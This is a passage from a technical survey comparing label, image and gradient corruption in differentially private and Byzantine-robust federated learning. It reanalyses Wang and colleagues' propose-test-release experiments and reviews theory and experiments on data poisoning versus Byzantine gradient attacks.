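After clipping, one record can move the trimmed sum by at most C, and the privacy noise ordinarily has to be scaled to that worst case. In most batches, though, one record can move the sum much less. Propose-test-release, a framework from 2009, takes advantage of such batches. *Generalized PTR*, a later extension, describes the aim as adding less noise when the dataset is "nice".

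Suppose someone adds a record with a very long gradient. It takes one of the F places among the dropped gradients, and the shortest gradient that was there before moves back into the sum. The sum changes by the length of that one gradient. If the dropped gradients include many short ones, the sum is therefore hard to move. In Wang and colleagues' settings for MNIST and EMNIST, where C is 1 and a batch has about 256 records, a round goes as follows:

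1. The server proposes a bound τ = 0.5 on how far one record can move the trimmed sum.
2. It counts how many of the F dropped gradients are no longer than τ. This count, the safety margin, is the number of records someone would have to change before the bound could fail. Because the count depends on private data, the server adds a little random noise to it and then checks whether the result exceeds 17.7.
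3. If it does, the server releases the trimmed sum with noise of standard deviation 0.55 in each coordinate. If it does not, the server releases the full sum of all the gradients, with noise of 1.1.

For example, when F is 64, the test almost certainly passes if 40 of the dropped gradients are shorter than 0.5, and almost certainly fails if only 10 are. With the threshold at 17.7, the chance of passing when the margin is zero is one in a hundred million.

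Wang and colleagues justify releasing everything after a failed test by arguing that F is usually larger than the true number of corrupted gradients, so a failure tends to mean that many honest gradients are long. Those gradients come from images that the model still gets wrong, and they are the most useful for training. The risk is that many of the long gradients may be corrupted.

The baseline runs no test. It always drops 25% of the batch and adds noise that matches C. Since it uses none of its privacy budget on testing, its noise level is 0.7, between the other method's two levels. Wang and colleagues chose these values so that the two methods lose the same amount of privacy in each round.

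Propose-test-release also changes F by 2% of the batch after every round, but the published descriptions disagree on the direction. The main text and the pseudocode raise F after a failed test and lower it after a passed one, while the list of settings in the appendix does the reverse. Only the first version is stable. A larger F takes in more short gradients and makes the next test easier to pass, so under the first version F stays near the level at which tests begin to pass. Under the second, each pass makes another pass more likely and each failure makes another failure more likely, until the server drops either everything or nothing. If it dropped everything, the model would learn nothing, and if it dropped nothing, the method would be ordinary DP-SGD with extra noise, which could hardly beat ordinary DP-SGD as this method did. The experiment therefore probably used the version in the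 pseudocode.

If so, the server releases the full, untrimmed sum in nearly half of the rounds or more when training is long, which Wang and colleagues do not mention. F moves in equal steps and cannot fall below zero, so passes can outnumber failures by at most 50 over a whole run, and going through MNIST once takes about 230 rounds. A noise level of 0.55 in half the rounds and 1.1 in the other half adds as much noise as a steady 0.87, which is more than the baseline's 0.7. Wang and colleagues credit the method's better accuracy to its smaller noise, but by this arithmetic it adds more noise overall, and its advantage would have to come from the rounds in which it keeps the long honest gradients.

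The privacy accounting has a gap too. Wang and colleagues' theorem for randomly sampled batches assumes a noise multiplier (σ, the noise divided by the most one record can contribute) of at least 4 for both kinds of release, but in the experiments the multiplier for the full sum was 1.1 or 2.2. The stated values of ε must therefore either come from another calculation or fall outside the proof. This matters more for comparing methods at equal ε than for comparing kinds of corruption within one method.

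### The corruptions and the networks

Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST (145,600 handwritten letters in 26 classes). They also took two larger networks already trained on the ImageNet photographs, VGG11 and ResNet18, and retrained only the last layer of each on CIFAR-10. They corrupted 0%, 10% or 20% of the data or gradients and averaged every result over five runs.

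In all of these settings, they tested random label flips, random noise on the images and random noise on the gradients. Both kinds of noise had a variance of 100. On EMNIST alone, they also tested two corruptions that they consider more severe, a label flip that changes label y to 25 − y and a sign flip.

Within each dataset, the noise multiplier was the same at both privacy budgets, so a larger ε allowed more rounds of training but did not make any single round less noisy. The experiment therefore shows little about how the effects of corruption change with the noise in each round.

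### Which corruption cost the most

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, propose-test-release reached 58.9% accuracy with clean data. With 20% corruption, its accuracy fell to 50.9% for random labels, 55.5% for noisy images and 56.3% for noisy gradients. The next table gives this method's change in accuracy, in percentage points, from clean data to 20% corruption for all ten combinations of network, dataset and privacy budget.

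| Setting | Clean accuracy | Random labels | Noisy images | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 7 | 58.9% | −8.0 | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | 60.1% | −7.0 | −2.8 | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, ε = 3 | 52.1% | −8.5 | −4.1 | −1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, ε = 5 | 52.9% | −6.5 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, ε = 3 | 43.2% | −6.7 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, ε = 5 | 47.2% | −7.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
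| EMNIST, ε = 2 | 76.4% | −3.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| EMNIST, ε = 2.5 | 81.0% | −1.8 | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| MNIST, ε = 3 | 91.4% | +1.3 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, ε = 5 | 92.8% | +1.3 | +0.1 | −2.5 |

On CIFAR-10, wrong labels did by far the most damage in every setting. The pattern was stronger for the baseline, whose accuracy with ResNet18 at ε = 3 fell from 39.0% to 26.2% when a fifth of the labels were wrong. With both pretrained networks, noisy images came second and noisy gradients third, for both methods and both privacy budgets. With the small CIFAR-10 network, the effects of noisy images and noisy gradients are too close to rank. The published tables don't include the spread across the five runs, so a difference of a point or less could be chance.

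The three kinds of corruption had no consistent ranking on the handwriting datasets. On EMNIST, random labels were the worst at ε = 2, and noisy gradients were the worst at ε = 2.5. On MNIST, corruption often improved the model.

One likely reason labels matter so much on CIFAR-10 is that the task is hard for these networks. In the earlier logistic-regression example, flipped labels changed the model's predictions only where the margin was small, and a model with 59% accuracy has small margins on many images.

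### Ordinary private training compared

On EMNIST, Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary DP-SGD, which does no trimming, unlike the two methods above. The table below gives accuracy at ε = 2. The baseline is listed as "fixed trimming", and a dash marks combinations that they did not test.

| Corruption | DP-SGD | Fixed trimming | Propose-test-release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 72.9% | 76.4% |
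| Random labels, 10% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| Random labels, 20% | 71.4% | 70.0% | 72.6% |
| Noisy images, 10% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 74.0% |
| Noisy images, 20% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Noisy gradients, 10% | 73.0% | 71.8% | 76.2% |
| Noisy gradients, 20% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 74.7% |
| Labels flipped by rule, 20% | – | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Sign flips, 20% | – | 65.1% | 75.7% |

On clean data, DP-SGD was the best of the three at both budgets. Fixed trimming scored 4.4 points lower because all the gradients it dropped were honest. It also did worse than DP-SGD in 8 of the 12 corrupted settings in which both ran (they did not both run in the other six, at ε = 2.5), so in most of these 12 settings trimming did more harm than the corruption it removed.

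Propose-test-release did better than DP-SGD in 11 of those 12 settings, by 1.4 points on average. At 20% corruption, DP-SGD fell an average of 5.3 points from its clean result, and propose-test-release scored 1.7 points higher than DP-SGD, recovering about a third of the loss. On clean data, it scored 0.9 points lower than DP-SGD at ε = 2 and 2.0 points lower at ε = 2.5. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely corruption is. The paper's headline comparison is with fixed trimming, which makes the gain look larger because fixed trimming does worse than no trimming at all.

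### Why more corruption sometimes raised accuracy

With fixed trimming on MNIST at ε = 5, accuracy rose from 81.3% on clean data to 89.2% with a tenth of the labels wrong and 92.5% with a fifth wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the server always dropping the quarter of the batch with the longest gradients. Those gradients come either from corrupted records or from clean ones that the model still misclassifies, so the server drops more clean records when fewer are corrupted.

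The server always drops the 64 longest gradients from a batch of 256. With clean data, it loses a quarter of the honest gradients, and these are the most informative ones. If 20% of the batch is corrupted and all 51 corrupted gradients are among the 64 longest, the server drops them instead of gradients from difficult honest images, and loses only 13 of the 205 honest gradients, or 6%.

The same account also covers why fixed trimming did worse on clean MNIST with the larger privacy budget, reaching 81.3% accuracy at ε = 5 against 87.5% at ε = 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that once the model classifies most images correctly, further training with heavy noise and without the hard images makes it forget what it had learned. This fits the experiment's setup, in which a larger budget means a longer run. With 20% wrong labels, where the server drops few honest gradients, the longer run did slightly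 better.

DP-SGD is the natural control because it drops nothing. On EMNIST, its accuracy fell with every increase in corruption, for all three kinds of corruption and both privacy budgets. Fixed trimming sometimes improved slightly on the same data as corruption rose. This supports the trimming explanation, although Wang and colleagues did not run DP-SGD on MNIST, where the large improvements occurred.

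Wrong labels may also help directly, by keeping a model from becoming overconfident. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 without privacy while some workers flipped labels by rule. It reached 92.4% accuracy, above the 91.7% they call ideal, even though their defence caught none of the corrupted workers in that test. They attribute the gain to label smoothing, a standard technique that deliberately softens the labels. But the gain was under one point, compared with eleven on MNIST, where accuracy also rose when images or gradients were noisy and the labels were correct. Smoothing could therefore explain at most a small part of the MNIST result.

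### The measurements against the calculation

In the idealised calculation, losing a fifth of the signal does as much harm as cutting ε by a fifth. EMNIST allows a rough check because its budgets of ε = 2.5 and ε = 2 differ by a fifth. On clean data, the accuracy of DP-SGD falls from 83.1% at ε = 2.5 to 77.3% at ε = 2. If noisy images and noisy gradients act like missing ones, corrupting 20% of either at ε = 2.5 should also reduce accuracy to about 77%. Random label flips should do somewhat more harm, since a wrong label pushes the model partly towards an arbitrary class and partly away from the right one.

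Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 79.4% for noisy images, 77.4% for random labels and 75.7% for noisy gradients. The calculation gets the size of the loss about right but the order wrong, because it predicts that noisy gradients should be among the mildest corruptions. After clipping, each noisy gradient is a random vector of length 1, and 51 of them add up to a vector of length about 7. In a network with 25,000 parameters, privacy noise of 0.7 in each coordinate has a total length of about 110, so the extra randomness should be negligible. Yet even a 10% share of noisy gradients lowered DP-SGD's accuracy by 6.5 points at this privacy budget. The calculation doesn't account for this drop, and the paper doesn't explain it.

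The CIFAR-10 results differ from the calculation in another way. When ε is cut by 30% on clean data, from 10 to 7, propose-test-release loses only 1.2 points. At ε = 10, it loses almost 3 points with 20% noisy images or noisy gradients, and 7 with random labels. Corruption clearly does more here than dilute the signal. For labels, this is probably because the optimum shifts, as in the logistic-regression example. The best fit to partly wrong labels is itself partly wrong, and training for longer or with less noise brings the model closer to that fit.

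Neither check is precise, because a larger ε in this experiment meant more rounds at the same noise level. On CIFAR-10, accuracy may have levelled off before the budget ran out. If so, comparing two budgets understates the benefit of less noise.

Flips by rule should do more harm than random flips because they all push the model toward the same mistake, and at ε = 2.5 they did. With propose-test-release, flipping 20% of labels by rule caused a drop of 4.4 points, compared with 1.8 for random flips. At ε = 2 the order was reversed, with drops of 2.6 points for flips by rule and 3.8 for random flips. This may be because the longer run at ε = 2.5 gives the model more time to learn a consistent mistake, but two budgets are too few to tell.

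### Sign flips and a rule that ignores direction

Among the corrupted settings, the gap between the two trimming methods was widest for a sign flip. At 20% on EMNIST, fixed trimming fell by 7.8 points at ε = 2 and 7.3 at ε = 2.5, while propose-test-release fell by 0.8 and 2.2. This is puzzling at first because a flipped gradient has the same length as the honest one. *FedSV* (2025), a proposal for a different defence, says sign flips are hard for some defences to detect because the magnitude is unchanged.

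Trimming by length should not help against flipped gradients, because flipping a gradient doesn't change its length. Suppose 100 records have true gradients that all point the same way. 20 are hard records with gradients of length 1, and 80 are easy records with gradients of length 0.1. If a fifth of each group is flipped, the full sum has length 0.6 × (20 + 8) = 16.8. Dropping the 25 longest gradients removes all the hard records and 5 easy ones, which reduces the sum to 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5. The share of flipped gradients stays the same, but the signal is almost four times weaker against the same noise.

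This suggests that the gap has little to do with detecting flipped gradients. Fixed trimming discards most of the signal in every round, then loses 40% of the remainder to the flips. Propose-test-release, if the pseudocode is right, keeps the full sum in about half of the rounds. Its ten-point lead would then come mostly from avoiding some of the harm that trimming causes. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Wang and colleagues don't report the run that would settle it, DP-SGD with sign flips.

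The arithmetic doesn't explain why propose-test-release at ε = 2 had the same accuracy, 75.7%, with 10% and 20% sign flips. The signal should have dropped from 0.8 to 0.6 of its size, and a weaker signal normally lowers accuracy on EMNIST. Perhaps the method does remove some flipped gradients. That could happen if the same records were flipped in every round, which Wang and colleagues do not specify. The model would get steadily worse on those records, their gradients would grow longer, and the server would drop them. However, differential privacy makes this less likely because it limits how much the model's behaviour on a record can depend on what that record contributed, so a flipped record should end up looking much like an honest one of the same kind.

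Without privacy noise, trimming gradients by length does appear to cope with sign flips. Gupta and colleagues had 8 of 40 workers reverse their gradients while training on MNIST, and their rule did about as well as the geometric median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and a version of Krum. The rule could achieve this without removing any of the reversed gradients. Leaving them all in would shrink the average gradient to 0.6 of its size, which without noise still leads to a good model, only more slowly.

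They also designed a fault to defeat their own rule, in which the server drops the f longest gradients, where f is the number of corrupted workers. Each corrupted worker reverses its gradient and scales it to the length of the (f + 1)-th longest honest one. Exactly f honest gradients are then longer, so the server drops those and keeps every corrupted one. Training became slow when many workers did this, but averaging each worker's gradients over several rounds before ranking them made it considerably faster.

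### Beyond one batch and a trusted server

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the server sees the gradient of every record before it adds any noise. In a federated system, the server usually receives one combined update from each worker, and a corrupted worker stays corrupted from round to round. *DP-BREM* (2023) studies this federated setting, with a trusted server and privacy for single records. It is designed to defend against workers whose distortions are too small to notice in any one round but add up over time, so its server aggregates the workers' momentum. It avoids rules like the median because, as explained earlier, they need too much privacy noise.

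Later papers have compared several corruptions under privacy, though with other protocols:

- *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) tests messages of pure noise, again with variance 100, and sign flips enlarged fivefold. The proposed method was weaker against the enlarged sign flips than earlier defences that also send single bits.
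- *Beyond Trade-offs* (2025) puts label flips, sign flips and four other attacks side by side at several noise levels. It keeps to levels at which the model remains useful, so it does not reach the point where noise and corruption together stop training.
- *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) reports that label flips hardly affected training without privacy, while the effect of added noise depended on the aggregation rule. Its differentially private variant failed to learn at all under label flips, with accuracy between 10% and 13%, and so reveals nothing about which corruption is worse under privacy.

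Two other papers hold the attack fixed and vary the privacy budget. *Giskard* (2026) does this for sign flips and other attacks, and *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) does it for label flips. None of the five papers uses the design of Wang and colleagues, whose ranking of labels above features and gradient noise on CIFAR-10 is still supported by only one experiment.

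That ranking also concerns corruption that no attacker had optimized to do harm. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), which does not involve privacy, found that random flips consistently did less damage than flips chosen to do the most harm. The chosen flips remained damaging under robust aggregation, partly because an attacker who can change only labels never sends an obvious outlier. An attacker could also exploit propose-test-release by learning that τ was 0.5 and keeping the length of every corrupted gradient just below it. The server would seldom drop these gradients, and they would help the test to pass.

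## Corrupted data and corrupted gradients compared in training without privacy

The studies in this section add no privacy noise. They address a question that the private experiments leave open, which is whether a worker that can only corrupt its data does less harm than one that can send any gradient. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it does, but they knew of no proof.

The conjecture is plausible because most gradients do not correspond to any data. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of most networks. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier point out in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) that the gradients a photograph could produce are therefore a small part of all possible gradients. A worker that can change only labels has even less choice, since with 16 images and ten classes it can pick from at most 10¹⁶ gradients.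 The gradients that data can produce may still include some that do as much harm as any others, and in one setting they provably do.

### When bad data can do whatever a bad gradient can

In personalised federated learning, each worker i keeps its own model θᵢ, and the server keeps a shared model ρ that ties them together. Training minimises the sum over all workers of

(loss of θᵢ on worker i's data) + λ · ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²

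and each worker sends the server the gradient of its second term, which pulls ρ towards θᵢ.

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker can steer ρ to a chosen target by sending false gradients if and only if it can bring ρ arbitrarily close to that target by supplying false data. The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and an attack whose gradients converge. It also assumes that any worker with enough consistent data learns the model that fits those data, whatever the other workers supply.

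The proof uses an intermediate attack, in which the attacker reports a fixed model. Once the false gradients converge, they match what a worker with some fixed model would send, so the attacker could have reported that model from the start. By the last assumption, honest training on enough data labelled in agreement with that model will produce it.

The theorem does not limit how many records the attacker may need, so the equivalence does not compare equal amounts of corruption. The theorem also assumes that the server adds up the gradients. A single worker can ruin such a sum, and the theorem shows that corrupted data alone is enough to do so. It does not show that corrupted data can do the same under a robust aggregation rule.

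Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested a protection that replaces the squared distance in the second term with a smoothed version of the distance itself. With the squared distance, a worker's pull on the shared model grows without limit as θᵢ moves away from ρ. The replacement keeps that pull from exceeding λ, much as clipping would, and in their experiments it stopped attackers from moving the shared model wherever they wanted.

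### Equal harm in training, unequal harm on new data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied a server that defends itself. Of the n workers, f are corrupted, with f below n/2. The honest workers' gradients differ from their average by a mean squared distance of at most ζ², and the gradients of single records within a worker have a variance of at most σ². The loss is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, so the gradient is zero only where the loss is lowest. The constant μ in this inequality measures how steeply the loss rises away from that minimum.

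Under these assumptions, no method based on gradients can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

(f/n) · ζ²/μ

even if the corrupted workers can only poison their data. The paper then proves that momentum combined with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean reaches this order against Byzantine workers. By this measure, a defence against arbitrary gradients gives up nothing that a defence against bad data could have kept.

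Corrupted data alone can force the server into error, as a small example shows. Suppose the data of nine workers favour a parameter value of 0 and the data of the tenth favour 9. If the tenth worker is corrupted, the right answer is 0. If the tenth is honest but has unusual data, and one of the nine is corrupted but holds data like the others', the right answer is the average over the nine honest workers, 9/9 = 1. The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so any rule must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. The corrupted worker needs only data that look like an honest worker's, and sending arbitrary gradients would not make the server's problem harder.

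The speed of training nearly matches as well. The number of rounds needed to get within e of the error floor includes a term of order

(1 + f)/n · σ²/(μe)

With 100 workers, the factor (1 + f)/n is 0.01 if all are honest and 0.21 if 20 are corrupted, so corruption removes most of the benefit of averaging out random variation across many workers. The rate guaranteed against Byzantine workers is slower than the limit for poisoned data by a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that no method can remove this second factor.

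They also compare corruption concentrated in some workers with corruption scattered across all of them. If every worker has b bad records among its m, the additional error is of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, which does not depend on ζ. When workers' data differ strongly, corrupting all the data of a tenth of the workers can therefore do more harm than corrupting a tenth of every worker's records.

These results concern the loss on the honest workers' own data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies the loss on data the model has not seen, where the two kinds of corruption have different effects. The paper uses uniform stability, which measures how much the expected loss on any record can change when a single honest training record changes. A model that depends heavily on single records can do well on its training data and badly on new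 data, and uniform stability is an upper bound on the gap between its average losses on the two.

Robust rules are more sensitive to single records than the plain average is. SMEA, the rule that Boudou and colleagues study, averages the n − f gradients that are closest together. If three workers send 0, −1 and 0.99, and f is 1, the closest pair is 0 and 0.99, and the rule returns 0.495. If changing one of the first worker's 50 records moves its gradient from 0 to −0.02, the closest pair becomes −0.02 and −1, and the rule returns −0.51. The plain average would move only from −0.003 to −0.01.

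For convex losses whose gradients are never longer than G, a learning rate η and T steps, corruption worsens stability by ηG²T times a factor of the following order:

| Number of corrupted workers f | Poisoned data | Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Below n/3 | f/(n − f) | at most √(f/(n − f)) |
| Between n/3 and a fixed margin below n/2 | f/(n − f) | √(f/(n − f)) |
| Close to n/2 | f/(n − f) | at least √(f/(n − 2f)) |

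Two things hold back a worker with poisoned data. It has to commit to its data before training starts, and its gradients can change only gradually as the model changes, because they come from the same smooth loss. A Byzantine worker can watch the other workers' messages and behave quite differently as soon as one honest record changes. In a constructed example, Boudou and colleagues prove that the gap between training and new data is larger under a Byzantine attack than under any data poisoning, by a factor of order

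(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

This expression is 2 when a third of the workers are corrupted and about 3 when 7 of 15 are.

Most experiments corrupt 10% or 20% of the workers, but the gap between corrupted data and corrupted gradients has not been proved when fewer than a third are corrupted. The square root in the first row is only an upper limit, so the true harm may be smaller. Boudou and colleagues simulated the range below a third with 15 workers holding one record each, and their Byzantine attack did substantially more harm than the worst data poisoning at every f from 1 to 7. It is not known whether the difference below n/3 is a constant factor or grows. The example also has a single parameter and was built to be as bad as possible, so it proves that the gap can exist but not how large it is in a real network.

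The three results are compatible. The 2022 equivalence does not involve a robust rule. In the 2024 paper's setting, honest workers draw fresh records in every round, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. Boudou and colleagues study robust rules on a fixed dataset, which is closer to practice. They suggest using cryptographic proofs that a worker computed its message from data it committed to in advance. Such proofs would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data, but training would still need a robust rule to handle that data.

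### Why the plain mean can beat robust rules on flipped labels

A worst-case bound for data poisoning covers any data a corrupted worker could use. Flipping the labels of real images is a much milder attack, and Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that the usual ranking of aggregation rules can then reverse, with the mean outperforming robust aggregators.

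Their argument starts from a simple identity. If a fraction a of the workers is corrupted, the plain mean of all the messages differs from the honest mean by

a · (corrupted mean − honest mean)

If no corrupted gradient lies further than D from the honest mean, the error is at most aD. A Byzantine worker can make D arbitrarily large. Wrong labels can increase D only to a limited extent, at least in softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes), because a record's gradient is at most twice as long as its feature vector, whatever its label. Peng and colleagues also measured D while training small neural networks and found that it stayed bounded.

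The guarantee for a robust rule depends instead on H, the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest mean. The rule's error can reach rH, and no rule can guarantee an r below a/(1 − 2a) when a is under a third. At 20% corruption (a = 0.2), r is at least 0.33. If the workers hold similar data, H is small and the robust rule has the better guarantee. If each worker holds a single class, an honest worker's gradient lies about as far from the mean as a mislabelled one, so H and D are of the same order and the mean has the better guarantee. In that case, the paper proves that no rule that treats all workers alike can improve on the mean by more than a constant factor.

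The final error in their theorems is the squared length of the gradient that remains after long training. The table below gives the upper bounds as multiples of H², with D = H and constants ignored. Centred clipping shortens each message's deviation from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly drops the message furthest from the average.

| Corruption ratio | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA |
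|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with ten workers, one of which flipped labels by the rule 9 − y. A parameter β sets how evenly the digits are spread over the workers, and a smaller β means greater heterogeneity. They included LFighter, a defence designed for label flips, which groups similar gradients and discards the smaller and denser groups. The accuracies for a two-layer network were:

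| β | Labels flipped by the one worker | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 5 | all | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
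| 0.03 | all | 83.1% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

At β = 0.01 the mean is the best rule, as predicted. It leads because it was already ahead on clean data, where the robust rules lost 3 to 14 points by discounting honest workers with unusual digits. It doesn't resist the flips better than the other rules do. The flips lowered its score by 9.5 points, the same drop as for FABA and a larger one than for the other three.

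The theory predicts the results poorly in the middle of the range. At β = 0.1, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points when the corrupted worker flipped all its labels. At β = 0.03, LFighter did 9 points better with all the labels flipped than with none. This is probably because LFighter discards fewer honest gradients when there are corrupted ones to discard, which is also the likely reason for Wang and colleagues' results with fixed trimming on MNIST.

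When the corrupted worker flipped each label with a probability of 40%, the mean lost at most half a point at any level of heterogeneity. The right label was still the more common one for each image, so the worker's gradient still pointed roughly the right way. The serious losses came at flip probabilities of 80% and 100%.

When Peng and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with one class per worker, the mean also did best, and it generally stayed ahead with two or three corrupted workers out of ten. They recommend the mean when data are very heterogeneous or when flipped labels disturb the gradients no more than heterogeneity already does. In softmax regression on evenly divided data, it was clearly worse than the robust rules.

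### Without a central server

Decentralised learning has no server, and each worker combines its model with those of its neighbours in a network. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to this case in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. With very heterogeneous data, the error of a weighted mean grows with the square of the corruption ratio in the whole network, while the error of the best robust rule in the class they analyse grows with the square of the highest corruption ratio in any honest worker's neighbourhood.

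The two errors can differ by a large factor. In one of the paper's test networks, called a fan, one of the ten workers is corrupted, but it accounts for a third of the models that some honest workers combine. If the constants are equal, the ratio of the two errors is then (1/3)² / (1/10)², or about 11. In a better connected network, where that share is one ninth, the ratio is about 1.2.

The robust rules also have no guarantee when the corrupted worker is the only link between two groups of honest ones. A rule that ignores this worker separates the groups. A worker with flipped labels still passes on what it has learned from its neighbours, so including its model in the average keeps the groups connected. When Peng and colleagues arranged ten workers in a line and gave each one different classes of CIFAR-100, the weighted mean was the most accurate, while the trimmed mean, FABA and LFighter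 lost a lot of accuracy. When the data was divided evenly, all the rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

### Labels and images chosen to do harm

The label flips in those tests followed a fixed rule, and an attacker who chooses which labels to change can do more damage. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, the attacker sees the current model and the gradients, and in every round changes a limited number of labels to whatever slows training most. Flipping as few as 5% of the labels noticeably reduced accuracy or made training unstable. With a two-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the damage under the median and the trimmed mean approached that of Little is Enough, a well-known gradient attack whose messages stay within the spread of honest ones.

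The comparison makes the label attack look stronger in two ways. The trimmed mean dropped only the highest and lowest 10% of the values, while the corruption ratio went up to 45%. Above 10%, the rule trims fewer values at each end than there are corrupted workers. The attacker could also relabel its data in every round, whereas an ordinary data poisoner has to stick with one dataset. That restriction is one of the two behind Boudou and colleagues' separation.

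For a fixed number of flips, the attack did more harm when the attacker could choose them from a larger pool of records. The workers in this experiment had similar data, so a larger pool only gave the attacker more candidates. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that concentrated corruption is worse.

The corrupted gradients were on average between 1.0004 and 1.03 times as long as the honest ones, so clipping would have barely weakened this attack. In the earlier logistic-regression example, flipped gradients became much longer than honest ones only once the model's predictions were confident. Here, predictions probably stayed uncertain for most records because the images had been scaled to unit length and the learning rate was low.

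An attacker who can also design the images has far more freedom. Bouaziz and colleagues started with a harmful gradient and constructed images that would produce a gradient close to it. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ran each setting four times and let the attacker add its images to every batch. With plain SGD and averaging, three of the four runs diverged when the attacker's share was 1%. Sending harmful gradients directly was more reliable. At the same 1%, every kind of gradient attack they tried reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing.

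The defences weakened the image attacks more than the direct gradient attacks. Under Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, gradient attacks still reduced the model to guessing, while the images slowed training and lowered accuracy. Without corruption, the network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after 4 passes over the data. With 20% designed images, it reached 61% to 63% after 17 to 34 passes. Multi-Krum, which averages the gradients closest to their neighbours, blocked most of the images but not those modelled on the Little is Enough attack. At a 5% share, these drastically reduced accuracy despite a version of Multi-Krum built to tolerate 10%. The image attack was weaker when the images had to stay close to real photographs. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that bad data can cause the same kinds of damage as bad gradients, including complete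 failure, but succeeds less often.

### The different traces of wrong labels and noisy images

Ordinary feature corruption is accidental and often hard to notice. In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with ten workers holding uneven data. They corrupted between two and eight workers. In 20% to 60% of those workers' records, they either replaced the label with a random wrong one that stayed the same in every round or added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 to the image.

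They then compared two signs that a record is corrupted. One is the model's loss on the record, which depends on the label. The other is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures its uncertainty about the image and does not depend on the label. The score below is the probability that a corrupted record looks more suspicious than a clean one from the same worker, where 0.5 is chance.

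| Corruption | Loss, CIFAR-10 | Loss, SVHN | Uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | Uncertainty, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 0.85 | 0.95 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Noisy images | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

A model that recognises a cat remains confident when the label says "dog", so the wrong label raises only the loss. Noise in the image makes the model less confident, which raises both measures slightly. Scott and colleagues caution that consistent label flips, which train the model to make one particular mistake, could have different effects from random ones.

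A record with a high loss usually has a long gradient, so aggregation rules that clip or trim by length should act more strongly on wrong labels than on mildly noisy images, which look nearly ordinary. Wang and colleagues' images were an extreme case, with much heavier noise.

Noisy images can still reduce accuracy. In *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues gave 30% of the workers training images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Their method, FedCRF, estimates how reliable each worker is and keeps, reduces or excludes its contribution. One version compares each update with the coordinate-wise median, and another checks whether the worker's model does better on a few clean examples held by the server. On CIFAR-10, the version with clean examples reached 82.7% accuracy, against 78.1% for the best existing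 method in the comparison. On Fed-ISIC2019, a set of skin images from six medical centres, the median version reached 62.0%, against 53.5% for the best existing method.

The methods were about equal on clean data, so most of these gains of 4.6 and 8.5 points must come from handling the noisy workers better. In the earlier calculation, workers with very noisy images did about as much harm as if they had dropped out, so excluding them would have gained little. That calculation assumed clipped gradients from single steps. In this experiment, each worker trained for two passes over its data before reporting, with no clipping, so a noisy dataset can shift the model further in a direction specific to that dataset.

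### Adding the privacy noise back

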